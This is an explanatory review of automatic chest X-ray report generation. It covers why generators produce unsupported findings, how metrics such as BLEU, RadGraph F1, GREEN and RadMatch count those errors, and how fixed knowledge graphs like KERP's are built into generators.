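# Knowledge graphs and learned knowledge bases in medical report generation, and whether they reduce unsupported statements

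## Radiology report generation and the statements an image does not support

Radiology report generation is the automatic writing of the text that accompanies a medical image, most often a chest X-ray. Radiologists usually write this text in two parts. The "findings" describe the heart, the lungs, the bones and any tubes or wires, and the "impression" gives the conclusion in a line or two. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning-based Research on Radiology Report Generation* (Liu, Tian and Song, 2023) includes a typical example. Its findings list a normal heart size, surgical clips, a small left pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), signs of enlarged lymph nodes and no pneumothorax (air in the same space). The impression mentions only the effusion and the lymph nodes. Most systems try to produce the findings.

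The generated drafts read well but often contain unsupported statements, meaning claims that aren't backed by the image or any other information given to the system. Many papers call these hallucinations. Some remedies give the system medical knowledge, in the form of a graph of diseases and anatomy, a memory filled from old reports, or a searchable store of sentences. Judging whether that helps requires knowing how the systems learn to write.

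### From image to text

Most systems have two neural networks. The first, an image encoder, turns the X-ray into vectors (lists of numbers), typically one for each small region of the image. The second, the generator, uses those vectors to produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the generator computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image vectors and the text so far. The system then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

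Attention is the operation that connects the text to the image. For the next token the generator computes a query vector *q*, and each image region *j* has a key vector *kⱼ* and a value vector *vⱼ*. The better a key matches the query, the larger that region's weight:

weightⱼ = exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*·*kₘ*/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to one, and the result is the weighted average of the value vectors. After the words "there is a small left", the weights would ideally be large on the lower left side of the chest, but the formula doesn't require this. The generator also applies attention to the words it has already written, so it can use both the image and the text to predict the next word, and the text alone is often enough.

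Training uses pairs of images and radiologists' reports. The usual objective is cross-entropy, which for a report of *n* tokens is

loss = −Σᵢ log p(*wᵢ* | *w₁*, …, *wᵢ₋₁*, image)

The training loss penalises the generator at each position for giving a low probability to the radiologist's actual next word. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Every token has equal weight, so in "no pneumothorax is seen", "is" and "seen" count as much as "no", although dropping "no" reverses the diagnosis. The loss does not measure whether a sentence is true of the patient.

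Training also differs from use. During training, the generator always continues the radiologist's own words, but in use it continues its own, so everything it writes after a wrong word builds on the mistake. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, repeat an earlier argument that this mismatch is one source of invented findings.

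### MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray

Two public collections supply the data for most studies. The larger is MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) assembled from a Boston hospital and described in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*. It covers patients who came to the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, and holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 people. With about 3.5 examinations per patient, an earlier image often existed when the radiologist wrote the report. Johnson and colleagues report that radiologists had a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and the previous imaging, which they could compare with the new image, whereas many generators receive only one image.

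IU X-ray is much smaller, with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports from two hospital systems in Indiana, according to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*. Many studies, including *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (Zhao, Xia and Li, 2026), use a subset of 2,955 reports and keep a fifth of it, about 590 reports, for testing. A finding present in one patient in fifty would appear in roughly a dozen of those, so results on this test set are weak evidence about rare disease.

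Scores on the MIMIC-CXR test set need some care when compared across papers, if only because the papers use test sets of different sizes. Ramesh and colleagues tested on 2,192 images. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, used 3,858 samples, and Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, used 5,159.

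### What the unsupported statements look like

The clearest kind of unsupported statement is a false finding. Zhao and colleagues describe a patient with a pacemaker for whom a large vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) added "mild enlargement of the heart". The radiologist's report does not mention this.

A statement can also name a real finding but get its location or severity wrong. Quigley and colleagues show a generated report that correctly mentions fluid on both sides, but puts a central venous catheter on the left when it is on the right and calls a moderately enlarged heart "top normal". Checking only whether the report mentions a catheter would miss the first error. The expert raters in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) therefore recorded errors of location and severity separately, with left-sided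 versus right-sided effusion and mild versus severe pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) as examples.

Report generation systems also commonly invent devices and procedures. For one patient with a history of heart surgery, a system in Fan and colleagues' comparison wrote that "cervical spinal fusion hardware is partially imaged", but the radiologist mentioned no metalwork in the neck. *ReXErr* (2024), a method for planting realistic errors in reports, has separate categories for adding a device, changing its name and changing its position.

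Generated reports may also refer to an earlier examination that the system never received, calling an opacity "unchanged" or a pneumothorax "new". *FineRadScore* (2024), a scheme for grading errors line by line, treats such a reference as an error that would not change treatment, provided the rest of the sentence is right. Its example is a consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) described as stable when there is no earlier examination for comparison. That grading seems fair for some findings, but it is harder to accept when a physician decides not to act because the report says "stable".

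In Fan and colleagues' study, physicians reviewed drafts for 22 examinations at a Chinese hospital and found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in all 22 drafts from the baseline system. Twenty drafts contained an unsupported comparison, and 15 contained an unsupported statement about a device or procedure, although only three of the examinations involved support devices and four followed surgery. The sample is very small, the review was not a formal blinded study, and the system had learned from Boston reports, so these rates should not be applied to other settings.

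An unsupported statement can still be true. If a generator writes "heart size unchanged" from a single image, the heart may well be unchanged, but the statement is a guess that a reader cannot distinguish from an observation. Omitting a real finding is a different failure, but a fair evaluation should also count it, because a system can avoid all false findings by reporting no findings.

### Why generators write them

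Report generators refer to earlier examinations partly because radiologists do, and the training objective rewards copying what radiologists write. Ramesh and colleagues searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 words that can refer to an earlier examination and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. "Unchanged" alone occurs in 28.5% and "stable" in 19.0%. The total somewhat overstates how many reports make comparisons, because "change" also occurs in phrases like "bony change", which describe the present image. Still, the training objective would penalize a generator that never wrote "unchanged". Quigley and colleagues found references to an earlier examination in 43.0% of their model's reports, and removing such sentences from the training text eliminated nearly all of them.

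*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had fluid drained from around the right lung. The report on the next X-ray lists a right pneumothorax, "new from prior exam". The radiologist had the earlier X-ray and was right to call it new. A generator trained to reproduce that report from the new image alone has no earlier image to compare, so it learns only that "new" follows "pneumothorax".

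The problem extends beyond comparisons and chest X-rays. Ultrasound archives keep only selected images from a live scan, so a report may summarise parts of the scan that nobody saved. *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026) therefore first checks whether the archived images can support each sentence of the radiologist's report, and only the sentences that pass become positive training examples.

The next cause is imbalance in the data. Normal images are common in MIMIC-CXR but do not quite dominate it. In the 248,263 frontal training images counted in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, "no finding" accounts for 33.3%, an enlarged heart for 19.7% and a lung lesion for 2.8%. Normal sentences do dominate the reports, because a report on a sick patient still lists everything that is normal. Fan and colleagues print radiologists'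 reports for two different patients, and both contain the sentence "No focal consolidation pleural effusion or evidence of pneumothorax is seen". Both also describe the outline of the heart as "stable and unremarkable". A generator can therefore produce a good part of a new report by repeating sentences it has memorized.

Quigley and colleagues found that their model's label precision, the share of asserted findings that are right, rose strongly with how common a finding was in the training data. They suggest that more balanced data could reduce invented findings. That may be true, but precision would be lower for rare findings even if the model detected them as well as common ones. For example, if a detector catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, 80% of its positive calls are right for a finding present in 20% of images, but only 32% are right for a finding present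 in 2.8%. Low precision on rare findings therefore does not by itself show that the model learned them badly, though with so few examples it probably did.

The remaining cause is that a generator can predict fluent text while making little use of the image. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, tested this by replacing the X-ray with a blank picture. They scored the reports on 2,347 examinations with a composite measure of quality, on which higher is better. Their own model, CheXLoc, fell by 0.434 from 1.226, while the other models fell by between 0.019 and 0.235. A small drop can mean that a model ignores the image, or that its reports were poor to begin with, so the size of the drop is a limited guide to how much a model uses the image. With a blank image, CheXLoc still scored about 0.79, more than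 the 0.694 that MAIRA-2, a model some 25 times its size, reached with the real X-rays. This points to a weakness in the measure as well as in the models.

In a more direct example from the same test, ten models were given a blank image. Five described abnormalities. The other five wrote reports without abnormal findings, which is about the best one can expect from systems not trained to reject invalid images. In a related test, MAIRA-2 still reported a pneumothorax after researchers masked the part of the image that contained it. These are single illustrated cases, so they don't show how often such errors occur. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for spine MRI, found a similar problem in leading models. Their reports closely resembled the radiologists' in meaning, but their balanced accuracy on structured diagnostic questions was 50–56%, where guessing gives 50%.

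### Medical knowledge and evidence about one patient

Remedies that add medical knowledge take a few basic forms. A knowledge graph is a set of medical concepts, called nodes, joined by relations, called edges. For example, the edge "located in" joins the nodes "effusion" and "pleura". People can write the graph by hand, or a program can extract it from reports. A learned knowledge base is a table of vectors learned from reports during training and then kept fixed. The generator reads from it using attention, as it does with image regions, but a row need not correspond to anything a doctor could name. Retrieval finds stored sentences, past reports or graph nodes that match the current image and passes them to the generator. Typically, one encoder turns the image into a vector, another does the same for each stored text, and the system selects the texts whose vectors are closest to the image's.

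All of these hold information about medicine or about other patients. Only the image and the patient's own record are evidence about the person being examined. Bayes' rule makes the division of labour exact:

odds of a finding after the image = odds before the image × P(image | finding) / P(image | no finding)

Medical knowledge can improve the estimate of the prior odds and teach a system which appearances go with which disease, but the value of the likelihood ratio still has to come from the particular image. For a lung lesion with a base rate of 2.8%, the prior odds are about 1 to 35. If the image shows a shadow that is ten times as likely with a lesion as without one, the probability rises to about 22%. If the image is blank, the ratio is one and the probability stays at 2.8%, however much the system has stored about lung lesions.

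Kang and colleagues' example draws on several sources. A graph could hold the general knowledge that draining fluid from the chest can let air in, and the patient's record shows that they had the procedure. Only the X-ray can show whether air did get in, and the previous X-ray is needed to tell whether the air is new. The graph alone could support the statement that a pneumothorax is a known complication, but not that this patient has one.

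*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) describes a scheme for nuclear medicine that draws a similar distinction, between statements that contradict anatomy and statements that depart from the particular input. A knowledge graph is well suited to catching the first kind, such as a pleural effusion placed in the liver. But most of the invented statements above are not of that kind. "Small left pleural effusion" is a plausible finding in a chest report, and no medical fact contradicts it when the patient has no effusion. The problem is worse for retrieval, because a sentence copied from a past report was probably true of another patient.

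## How unsupported statements are counted

An invented pleural effusion reads like any other sentence in a chest report, so detecting it requires checking the report against another source. Physicians can check it against the image, but most studies test on hundreds or thousands of reports and use a program to compare each generated report with a reference report written by the radiologist. These programs differ a lot in what they compare, and many of the scores that papers publish don't count unsupported statements.

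### Word overlap

The oldest scores come from machine translation and text summarisation. BLEU-1 is the share of the generated text's words that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for texts that are too short. BLEU-4 combines the shares for single words and for runs of two, three and four words. ROUGE measures how much of the reference also occurs in the generated text.

*When Radiology Report Generation Meets Knowledge Graph* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how this fails by changing "without" to "with" in the sentence "there are increased interstitial markings without evidence of focal airspace disease". Ten of the eleven words still match, so BLEU-1 is about 0.9, although the new sentence reports a disease that the original rules out. Even BLEU-4, which depends on word order, is about 0.70 for this pair. *CogRad* (Khan, Maqsood and colleagues, 2026) compares six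 systems on IU X-ray, and their BLEU-4 scores range from 0.165 to 0.201. A whole report is harder to match than one sentence, but the gap gives some idea of how little a reversed diagnosis lowers the score.

The problem also appears in larger tests. ReXVal is a public set of 200 reports, four for each of 50 chest X-rays, in which six radiologists counted the errors. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of reports on the same X-ray and checked whether each score favoured the one with fewer false findings and omissions. BLEU-4 did so for 45.1% of the pairs and ROUGE-L for 50.2%, neither significantly better than chance. When they compared reports across different X-rays, BLEU-4 rose to 70.7%. They attribute such gains to report length, which correlates with the radiologists' error counts. A higher BLEU score is therefore not evidence that a system invents fewer findings.

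### Labels, and two reports with the same score

Label scores compare findings instead of words. A labeller is a program that reads a report and marks each of 14 categories, such as pneumothorax or support devices, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The CheXpert labeller does this with hand-written rules. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses a language model trained first on the output of a rule-based labeller and then on a small set of expert annotations. It was more accurate than the best earlier rule-based labeller.

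The comparison treats the reference as the truth. A true positive (TP) is a finding that both reports assert, a false positive (FP) appears only in the generated report, a false negative (FN) appears only in the reference, and a true negative (TN) appears in neither. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

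false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Suppose the reference has four positive findings. Report A states two findings, both correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Report B states eight, four of them correct, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Both have an F1 of 0.67, so a paper that reports only F1 does not show that A contains no false findings while B contains four.

Report B also shows how much a "hallucination rate" depends on the denominator. Half of its assertions are false. Its false-positive rate is 40%, because it asserts four of the ten categories (out of 14) that are absent from the reference. Fan and colleagues' physicians counted reports with at least one false finding, and by that measure B counts as one bad report, the same as if it had a single false finding.

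Guessing can raise F1. If a generator adds a finding that has probability *p* of being in the reference, the numerator of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) rises by 2*p* on average and the denominator rises by exactly 1. The expected score therefore rises whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. Report A would gain from any extra finding with a better than one-in-three chance of being right, although most findings just above that threshold would be false. For a weaker system with an F1 of 0.33, the threshold is about one in six.

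Precision and the false-positive rate can also rank findings in opposite orders, as they do for the report generator in *MAIRA-1* (2023). It asserted pneumonia in 2.7% of the cases where the reference had none, but only 22.1% of its pneumonia claims were right. For an enlarged heart, the false-positive rate was 23.8%, but 61.7% of the claims were right. The reason is again the base rate, since 5% of the references mention pneumonia and 37% mention an enlarged heart. The model made about 60 false claims of pneumonia and 370 of an enlarged heart. A physician therefore has more reason to doubt a pneumonia claim, but fixing the heart claims would remove far more errors.

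Labels leave out a lot. One category covers all support devices, so Quigley and colleagues' misplaced catheter would pass as correct.

### RadGraph, and graphs of whole collections

*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a finer scheme that turns each report into a small graph. Its nodes, called entities, are words or short phrases, each labelled as anatomy or as an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Entities are connected by the relations "located at", "modify" and "suggestive of". In "small left pleural effusion", the observation "effusion" is located at the anatomy "pleural", "small" modifies "effusion" and "left" modifies "pleural".

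Radiologists annotated 500 reports in this way, and a model trained on them then annotated 220,763 reports from MIMIC-CXR. On held-out MIMIC-CXR reports, the model's F1 against radiologists was 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations. On reports from a second hospital, it was 0.91 and 0.73. Any score that relies on the model therefore includes some of its errors, mostly in the relations.

RadGraph F1 applies the scheme to the generated report and the reference, and computes F1 over the entities and relations they share. This captures location and severity better than 14 labels do, and some researchers also use the score as a training reward. But it scores each entity and relation separately, so a false statement can get partial credit. For example, a system might write "pleural effusion" where the reference has "no pleural effusion". If only entities count, and both wording and type must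 match, "pleural" matches and "effusion" doesn't, so the false statement gets an F1 of 0.5.

Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Knowledge Gaps in Radiology Report Generation Models through Knowledge Graphs*, used the same three relations to compare whole collections of reports. Their system, ReXKG, builds one graph from radiologists' reports on 24,086 examinations and another from a model's reports on the same examinations. The simplest of its measures takes each of the *N* concepts in the radiologists' graph, finds the most similar concept in the model's graph, and averages the similarities *sᵢ*:

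node similarity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *sᵢ*

Another measure is the correlation between the two graphs in how often pairs of concepts occur together. A third is the share of the most important linked pairs that also appear in the model's graph.

A second batch of radiologists' reports from the same source had a node similarity of 0.970, while the broadest models reached about 0.80. All the models had gaps in their coverage of medical devices. They tended to call an opacity "mild" or "moderate" but never "severe" or "subtle", and most gave measurements for only a few disorders. They also used words such as "unchanged" and "improved" although they had received no earlier examination, and the researchers suspect that these comparisons are hallucinated.

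ReXKG measures a model's vocabulary and gives little information about whether its reports are true. If someone shuffled the reports among the patients, the graph built from them would stay the same, but most of the reports would be wrong. Extra concepts in the model's graph also don't lower the node similarity. Added medical knowledge could therefore improve coverage while producing more false findings.

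### Metrics that name the errors

Newer metrics use a language model to compare the two reports. For GREEN, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 analyse 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained a smaller model to do the same. It counts the matched findings and sorts the errors into six types: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the reference doesn't make, and a missing comparison. It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. The score is

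GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

Report A has two matches and two omissions, and report B has four matches and four false findings. If every error is significant, both again get the same GREEN score, 0.5, although the counts used to compute it differ. A study of unsupported statements that uses GREEN should report the number of false findings as well as the score.

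On ReXVal, the GREEN score has a correlation of 0.63 with the radiologists' error counts, against 0.47 for RadGraph F1. The radiologists' correlations with one another range from 0.48 to 0.64. GREEN's own error count has a higher correlation with the radiologists' counts than its score does, at 0.79.

*MAIRA-2* (2024) evaluates its generator with RadFact, which scores the two directions separately. A language model splits the generated and reference reports into phrases with one finding each and checks whether the other report supports each phrase. Logical precision is the share of generated phrases that the reference supports, and logical recall is the share of reference phrases that the generated report supports. One example report has a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.75, so the reference doesn't support about a fifth of its phrases. Report A would have a precision of 1 and a recall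 of 0.5, and report B would have the reverse.

One minus logical precision is close to what most people mean by a hallucination rate, but correct statements about normal findings lower it. If report B contained eight more correct sentences, such as "no pneumothorax", its precision would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 even though it would still have the same four false findings.

### Matching finding by finding

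Several metrics from 2026 make the individual comparisons visible, so that a person can check them. In RadSEM, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, describe, a language model rewrites both reports as sentences with one finding each. It then pairs sentences that mean the same and could both be true of the patient. "No effusion" can't pair with "effusion", so a contradiction earns no credit for shared words. Abnormal findings and normal statements each get a score:

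F1 = 2*M* / (2*M* + *U*ref + *U*gen)

*M* is the matched credit, which can be partial if one sentence is vaguer than the other, and the two *U* terms count the unmatched sentences in the reference and the generated report. The final score weights abnormal findings at 0.9 and normal statements at 0.1. In one example, a report matches four abnormal findings and 15 normal statements but wrongly states that the patient has no scoliosis and no prominent aortic knob (a bulge in the outline of the main artery). The two missed abnormalities lower the abnormal score to 8/10 = 0.80, the two false normal statements lower the normal score to 30/32 = 0.94, and the weighted total is 0.81.

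To test RadSEM, Yang and colleagues made five versions of each of 2,448 real reports, from a harmless paraphrase to a complete reversal. RadSEM ranked all five versions correctly for 81.9% of the reports, and GREEN did so for 5.3%. The test mostly covers denied findings, because the intermediate versions only turn abnormal findings into normal ones and invented abnormalities appear only in the complete reversal. It also did not compare the rankings with radiologists' judgments.

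RadMatch (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence of that kind. It also extracts and matches individual findings, but it reports a count of errors, split into missed and unsupported findings. It rates the urgency of each finding and leaves routine ones out of the main count. An extra finding counts as unsupported only if it is abnormal. If all the findings were significant, report A would have two errors and report B four, so a simple count would separate two reports that F1 and GREEN score equally.

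RadMatch's correlation with the radiologists' error counts on ReXVal is 0.79, which Corbière and colleagues compare with 0.63 for GREEN. But GREEN's plain error count also reaches 0.79, so the gap may be due more to GREEN's formula than to how well GREEN detects errors. The more convincing test is an audit in which three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 examinations. They confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They agreed less often with its urgency ratings, and downgraded 25 of the 100 errors it had rated significant.

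RadRef scores a report without comparing it to a reference. A vision-language model estimates, for each of 69 findings, the probability that the image shows it. Asserting a finding adds that probability minus 3/4 to the score, denying it adds 1/4 minus the probability, and leaving it out adds nothing. An assertion therefore raises the score only if the finding is more than 75% likely, whereas it would raise report A's expected F1 if the finding were more than 33% likely. RadRef-FF separately counts assertions of findings with a probability below 25%.

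The second model can also be wrong about the image. RadRef matched the radiologists on 73.1% of the ReXVal pairs when it used the vision-language model MedGemma-27B, but on only 43.3%, which is worse than guessing, when it used the smaller MedGemma-4B.

### Agreement with radiologists on false findings

Most validations count all errors together. Schwartz and colleagues separate false findings from omissions, which matters here because a metric can detect omissions well but false findings poorly. The table shows the percentage of ReXVal pairs in which each metric rated the report with fewer false findings as better, and the same for omissions. Guessing gives 50%, and no value below 57% is significantly better than that. The last column, from another test on 150 examinations, gives the percentage in which an empty report scored higher than MAIRA-2's, with ties counting half. CRIMSON is a 2026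 metric that uses a language model to weight errors by clinical significance.

| Metric | Fewer false findings | Fewer omissions | Empty report wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42.2% | 49.1% | 1.0% |
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 63.6% | 21.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% | 6.7% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 10.7% |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | no figure |
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 54.7% |
| RadRef | 69.8% | 70.2% | 30.7% |

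CheXbert F1, which many papers use to measure clinical accuracy, couldn't reliably identify the report with fewer false findings. RadGraph F1 could, but it wasn't useful for identifying the report with fewer omissions.

These numbers may overstate how well the metrics perform on machine-written reports, because ReXVal consists of real reports on other patients, which automatic scores selected for their similarity to the reference. Schwartz and colleagues therefore had two radiologists mark the errors in 100 reports from MAIRA-2 and another generator, LLaVA-Rad. In ranking these reports by false findings, CRIMSON agreed with each radiologist on about 76% of pairs, RadFact on 58%, and GREEN on 52% with one and 59% with the other. Only CRIMSON was significantly better than chance for both radiologists.

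The radiologists didn't agree well with each other either. The reliability of a single reader's error count was 0.21, where 1 is perfect, so some of the metrics' apparent failures are probably due to noise in the radiologists' counts. Still, a small improvement in one of these scores is weak evidence that a system makes fewer unsupported statements.

### Saying less

A generator that needs more certainty before it asserts a finding will make fewer false claims but miss more real findings. CRIMSON, the best metric for false findings, scored an empty report above MAIRA-2's more than half the time (last column of the table). A report with more false findings than true ones may be worse than none, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but a system could score well on such a metric by writing very little.

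Corbière and colleagues compared report-generation models with a fixed text that describes everything as normal, whatever the image. On MIMIC-CXR, this text has 2.53 significant errors per report, none of them an invented abnormality. Only three of ten chest X-ray models did significantly better, and the best had 2.08 errors per report. CT models made significantly more errors than the normal text in 38 of 41 test runs because they added more unsupported findings than they correctly reported.

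Some of these additions had little to do with the scan. The model CT-CHAT reported atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) in 57% of the patients whose reference mentions it, and in 49% of the others. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so the statement barely changes the odds that the patient has the condition. For another model, NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%, a ratio of about 4.3. A third model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 86% of the patients whose reference describes a prostate.

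For this reason a hallucination rate means little without the miss rate beside it. Khan and colleagues publish both for CogRad, a generator from July 2026 that rechecks its draft sentence by sentence and rewrites the report if its confidence in any sentence is too low. They use a word list that takes account of negation to extract the diseases and devices from both reports, and define the rates as follows:

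hallucination rate = generated entities absent from the reference / all generated entities

miss rate = reference entities absent from the generated report / all reference entities

On IU X-ray, CogRad's hallucination rate was 0.437 and its miss rate was 0.439. On CheXpert Plus, a large collection from a California hospital, the rates were 0.441 and 0.409. So even after the rechecking, more than two in five of the diseases and devices CogRad named were not in the radiologist's report.

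It is hard to judge whether CogRad's rates are good or bad because Khan and colleagues give no other system's rates for comparison. Their ablation removes the training signal for the checking component but reports only word-overlap scores, so it doesn't show whether that component reduces unsupported statements. The list of frequently hallucinated entities includes "no finding", so some of the counted hallucinations are false reassurance. The two rates on CheXpert Plus imply an F1 of about 0.57, while the published entity F1 is 0.268. Averaging over reports instead of pooling them could explain part of that gap, but averaging also makes the figures hard to compare with those from other studies.

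CogRad also illustrates how much word overlap can differ from accuracy. On CheXpert Plus, its BLEU-4 was 0.316, about three times that of the other systems, and its RadGraph F1 was 0.162. On IU X-ray, its BLEU-4 was lower, at 0.201, but its RadGraph F1 was nearly twice its CheXpert Plus score.

### What the reference leaves out

All of these measures except RadRef treat a finding that is missing from the reference as if it were missing from the image. Radiologists leave out findings that are minor or already known, and they leave out others by mistake. If the X-rays showed a quarter of the findings that CogRad's references lacked, its hallucination rate would be about 0.33 instead of 0.44. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge the problem and estimate how much it could matter. On two of the CT datasets, between 43% and 69% of the unsupported claims would have to be correct before even the most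 favourable run matched the normal text, which seems a large share to attribute to radiologists' omissions.

Comparisons between systems are safer than absolute rates, but only if the systems write in similar detail. A system that correctly mentions old rib fractures and mild scarring will lose points whenever the radiologist left them out. This could count against a generator with added medical knowledge, if the knowledge leads it to describe more. Comparing a generated report with the radiologist's also won't reveal a nodule that both the generator and the radiologist missed.

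Comparing a draft with the radiologist's report can also make an unsupported statement look correct. If the radiologist compared two X-rays and wrote "unchanged", and a generator with only the new X-ray guesses "unchanged", GREEN and RadMatch count no error. RadSEM removes comparisons before scoring, and RadRef doesn't score changes over time. Yet such comparisons were common in the drafts that physicians reviewed for Fan and colleagues. Counting them requires knowing what the generator received. If it received only a single image, a search for words like "unchanged" finds most of them.

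## Fixed graphs of chest findings inside the generator

Early systems that added medical knowledge to a report generator used the same small graph for every patient. Each node is a finding, such as an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion, and the links join findings that affect the same organ or often occur together. Only the values of the nodes change with each X-ray. The idea is that a generator working from a list of findings will rely less on memorised sentences than one working from raw image regions.

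Few of the papers measure whether false findings become rarer. The systematic review by Liu and colleagues lists the metrics used to evaluate 45 report generators, and about half were scored only on word overlap. The best available evidence for several of the systems below is therefore indirect.

### Abnormality nodes and templates in KERP

Li, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge-driven Encode, Retrieve, Paraphrase for Medical Image Report Generation*, described a system called KERP. For IU X-ray they collected 80 abnormalities that radiologists often mention, such as "low lung volumes", and made each one a node. The weight of the link between two nodes is mostly fixed in advance:

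link weight = 0.9 × co-occurrence + 0.1 × attention

Co-occurrence measures how often the two abnormalities appear together in the training reports, while the attention part depends on the current image. At each step, a node adds a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors to its own, so visual evidence for one abnormality also changes the vectors of those that usually accompany it. *A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation* calls this an architectural bias. This bias helps when an accompanying abnormality is present but hard to see, but it can also suggest an abnormality the patient doesn't have.

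KERP then picks sentences from a list of 87 templates, and another network rewrites them to fit the patient. One template describes over-expanded lungs, a flattened diaphragm and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For a patient who has only over-expanded lungs, this template adds two unsupported statements unless the rewriting removes them. The rewriting raised BLEU-1 from 0.455 to 0.482 but lowered CIDEr, a word-overlap score that gives more weight to rare phrases, from 0.318 to 0.280. Li and colleagues conclude that the raw templates contained more of the significant phrases and that the rewriting replaced some of them with smoother, more common wording.

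The main clinical evidence for KERP's graph comes from classification. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random image with a finding higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A plain image classifier reached an AUC of 0.612 for the abnormalities in IU X-ray. The graph raised this to 0.674, and a second graph, of 14 disease labels, raised it to 0.686. That is a fairly large gain from a low starting point, but it applies to the classifier, not to the sentences in the report.

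Li and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare 100 generated reports with the radiologists' reports. The workers preferred KERP's version 57% of the time and an older system's 24% of the time. They judged correctness, fluency and coverage together, and they weren't radiologists, so the result gives little information about false findings.

### Twenty findings grouped by organ

Zhang and colleagues built a simpler graph that later systems reused, described in the same 2020 paper as the "with" and "without" example. It has 20 nodes for categories such as effusion, pneumothorax, pneumonia, medical device and normal. Two findings are linked if they belong to the same organ or body part. For example, effusion and pneumothorax are linked because both occur between the lung and the chest wall. An additional global node represents the whole image and is linked to every other node.

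The system first computes a starting vector for each node. An image encoder divides the X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid and produces a vector *xⱼ* for each of the 256 positions. Each finding *k* has its own learned vector *uₖ*, which produces a separate attention map over the grid:

αₖⱼ = exp(*uₖ*·*xⱼ*) / Σₘ exp(*uₖ*·*xₘ*)

*fₖ* = Σⱼ αₖⱼ *xⱼ*

The starting vector *fₖ* is a weighted average of the image, with the largest weights at the positions the system has learned to associate with that finding. The global node starts with the plain average over all positions.

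Graph convolution then mixes the vectors of linked nodes. If *F* is a matrix with one column per node, each layer computes

*M* = ReLU(BN(*W*₁*FA*))

*F*ₙₑₓₜ = ReLU(BN(*W*₂[*F*; *M*]))

The matrix *A* contains the links, scaled so that a node doesn't receive a larger message just because it has more neighbours. *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned weights, BN (batch normalisation) rescales the numbers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first line combines the vectors of each node's neighbours into a message, and the second combines that message with the node's own vector. After one layer, effusion's vector contains information from pneumothorax and from the global node. After two layers, it can contain information from any finding, because the global node connects every pair.

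This graph contains little medical knowledge. *A* records only which nodes are linked, without named relations such as "located in" or "caused by". "Normal" has no organ group, and nothing in *A* prevents "normal" and "pneumothorax" from both having high values in the same patient. A single node covers all effusions, left or right, small or large. *Attributed Abnormality Graph Embedding for Clinically Accurate X-Ray Report Generation* therefore proposes an automatically built graph with finer attributes. The fixed graph also has no node for an earlier examination, so it has no obvious way to prevent invented comparisons.

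Training has two stages. In the first, the system learns to classify the findings, and an extra loss makes each node's starting vector predict its own finding. Without that loss, nothing would force the node called "effusion" to represent effusions. Zhang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and the graph and train a decoder to write the report. For each sentence, the decoder computes a score for every node from the node's vector *eᵢ* and its own current state *h*:

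*aᵢ* = *w*·tanh(*W*₃*eᵢ* + *W*₄*h*)

It turns these scores into attention weights and passes the weighted average of the node vectors to a network that generates the sentence word by word. Because the first stage is frozen, training on reports can't correct a node that recognises its finding poorly.

### MIRQI and the matched comparison

To evaluate the reports, Zhang and colleagues introduced the Medical Image Report Quality Index, or MIRQI. A program extracts the findings from both reports, marks each as asserted, denied or uncertain, and collects attributes such as "small" or "right". With TP, FP, FN and TN as before, the two main scores are

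MIRQI precision = 0.8 × TP / (TP + FP) + 0.2 × TN / (TN + FN)

MIRQI recall = 0.8 × TP / (TP + FN) + 0.2 × TN / (TN + FP)

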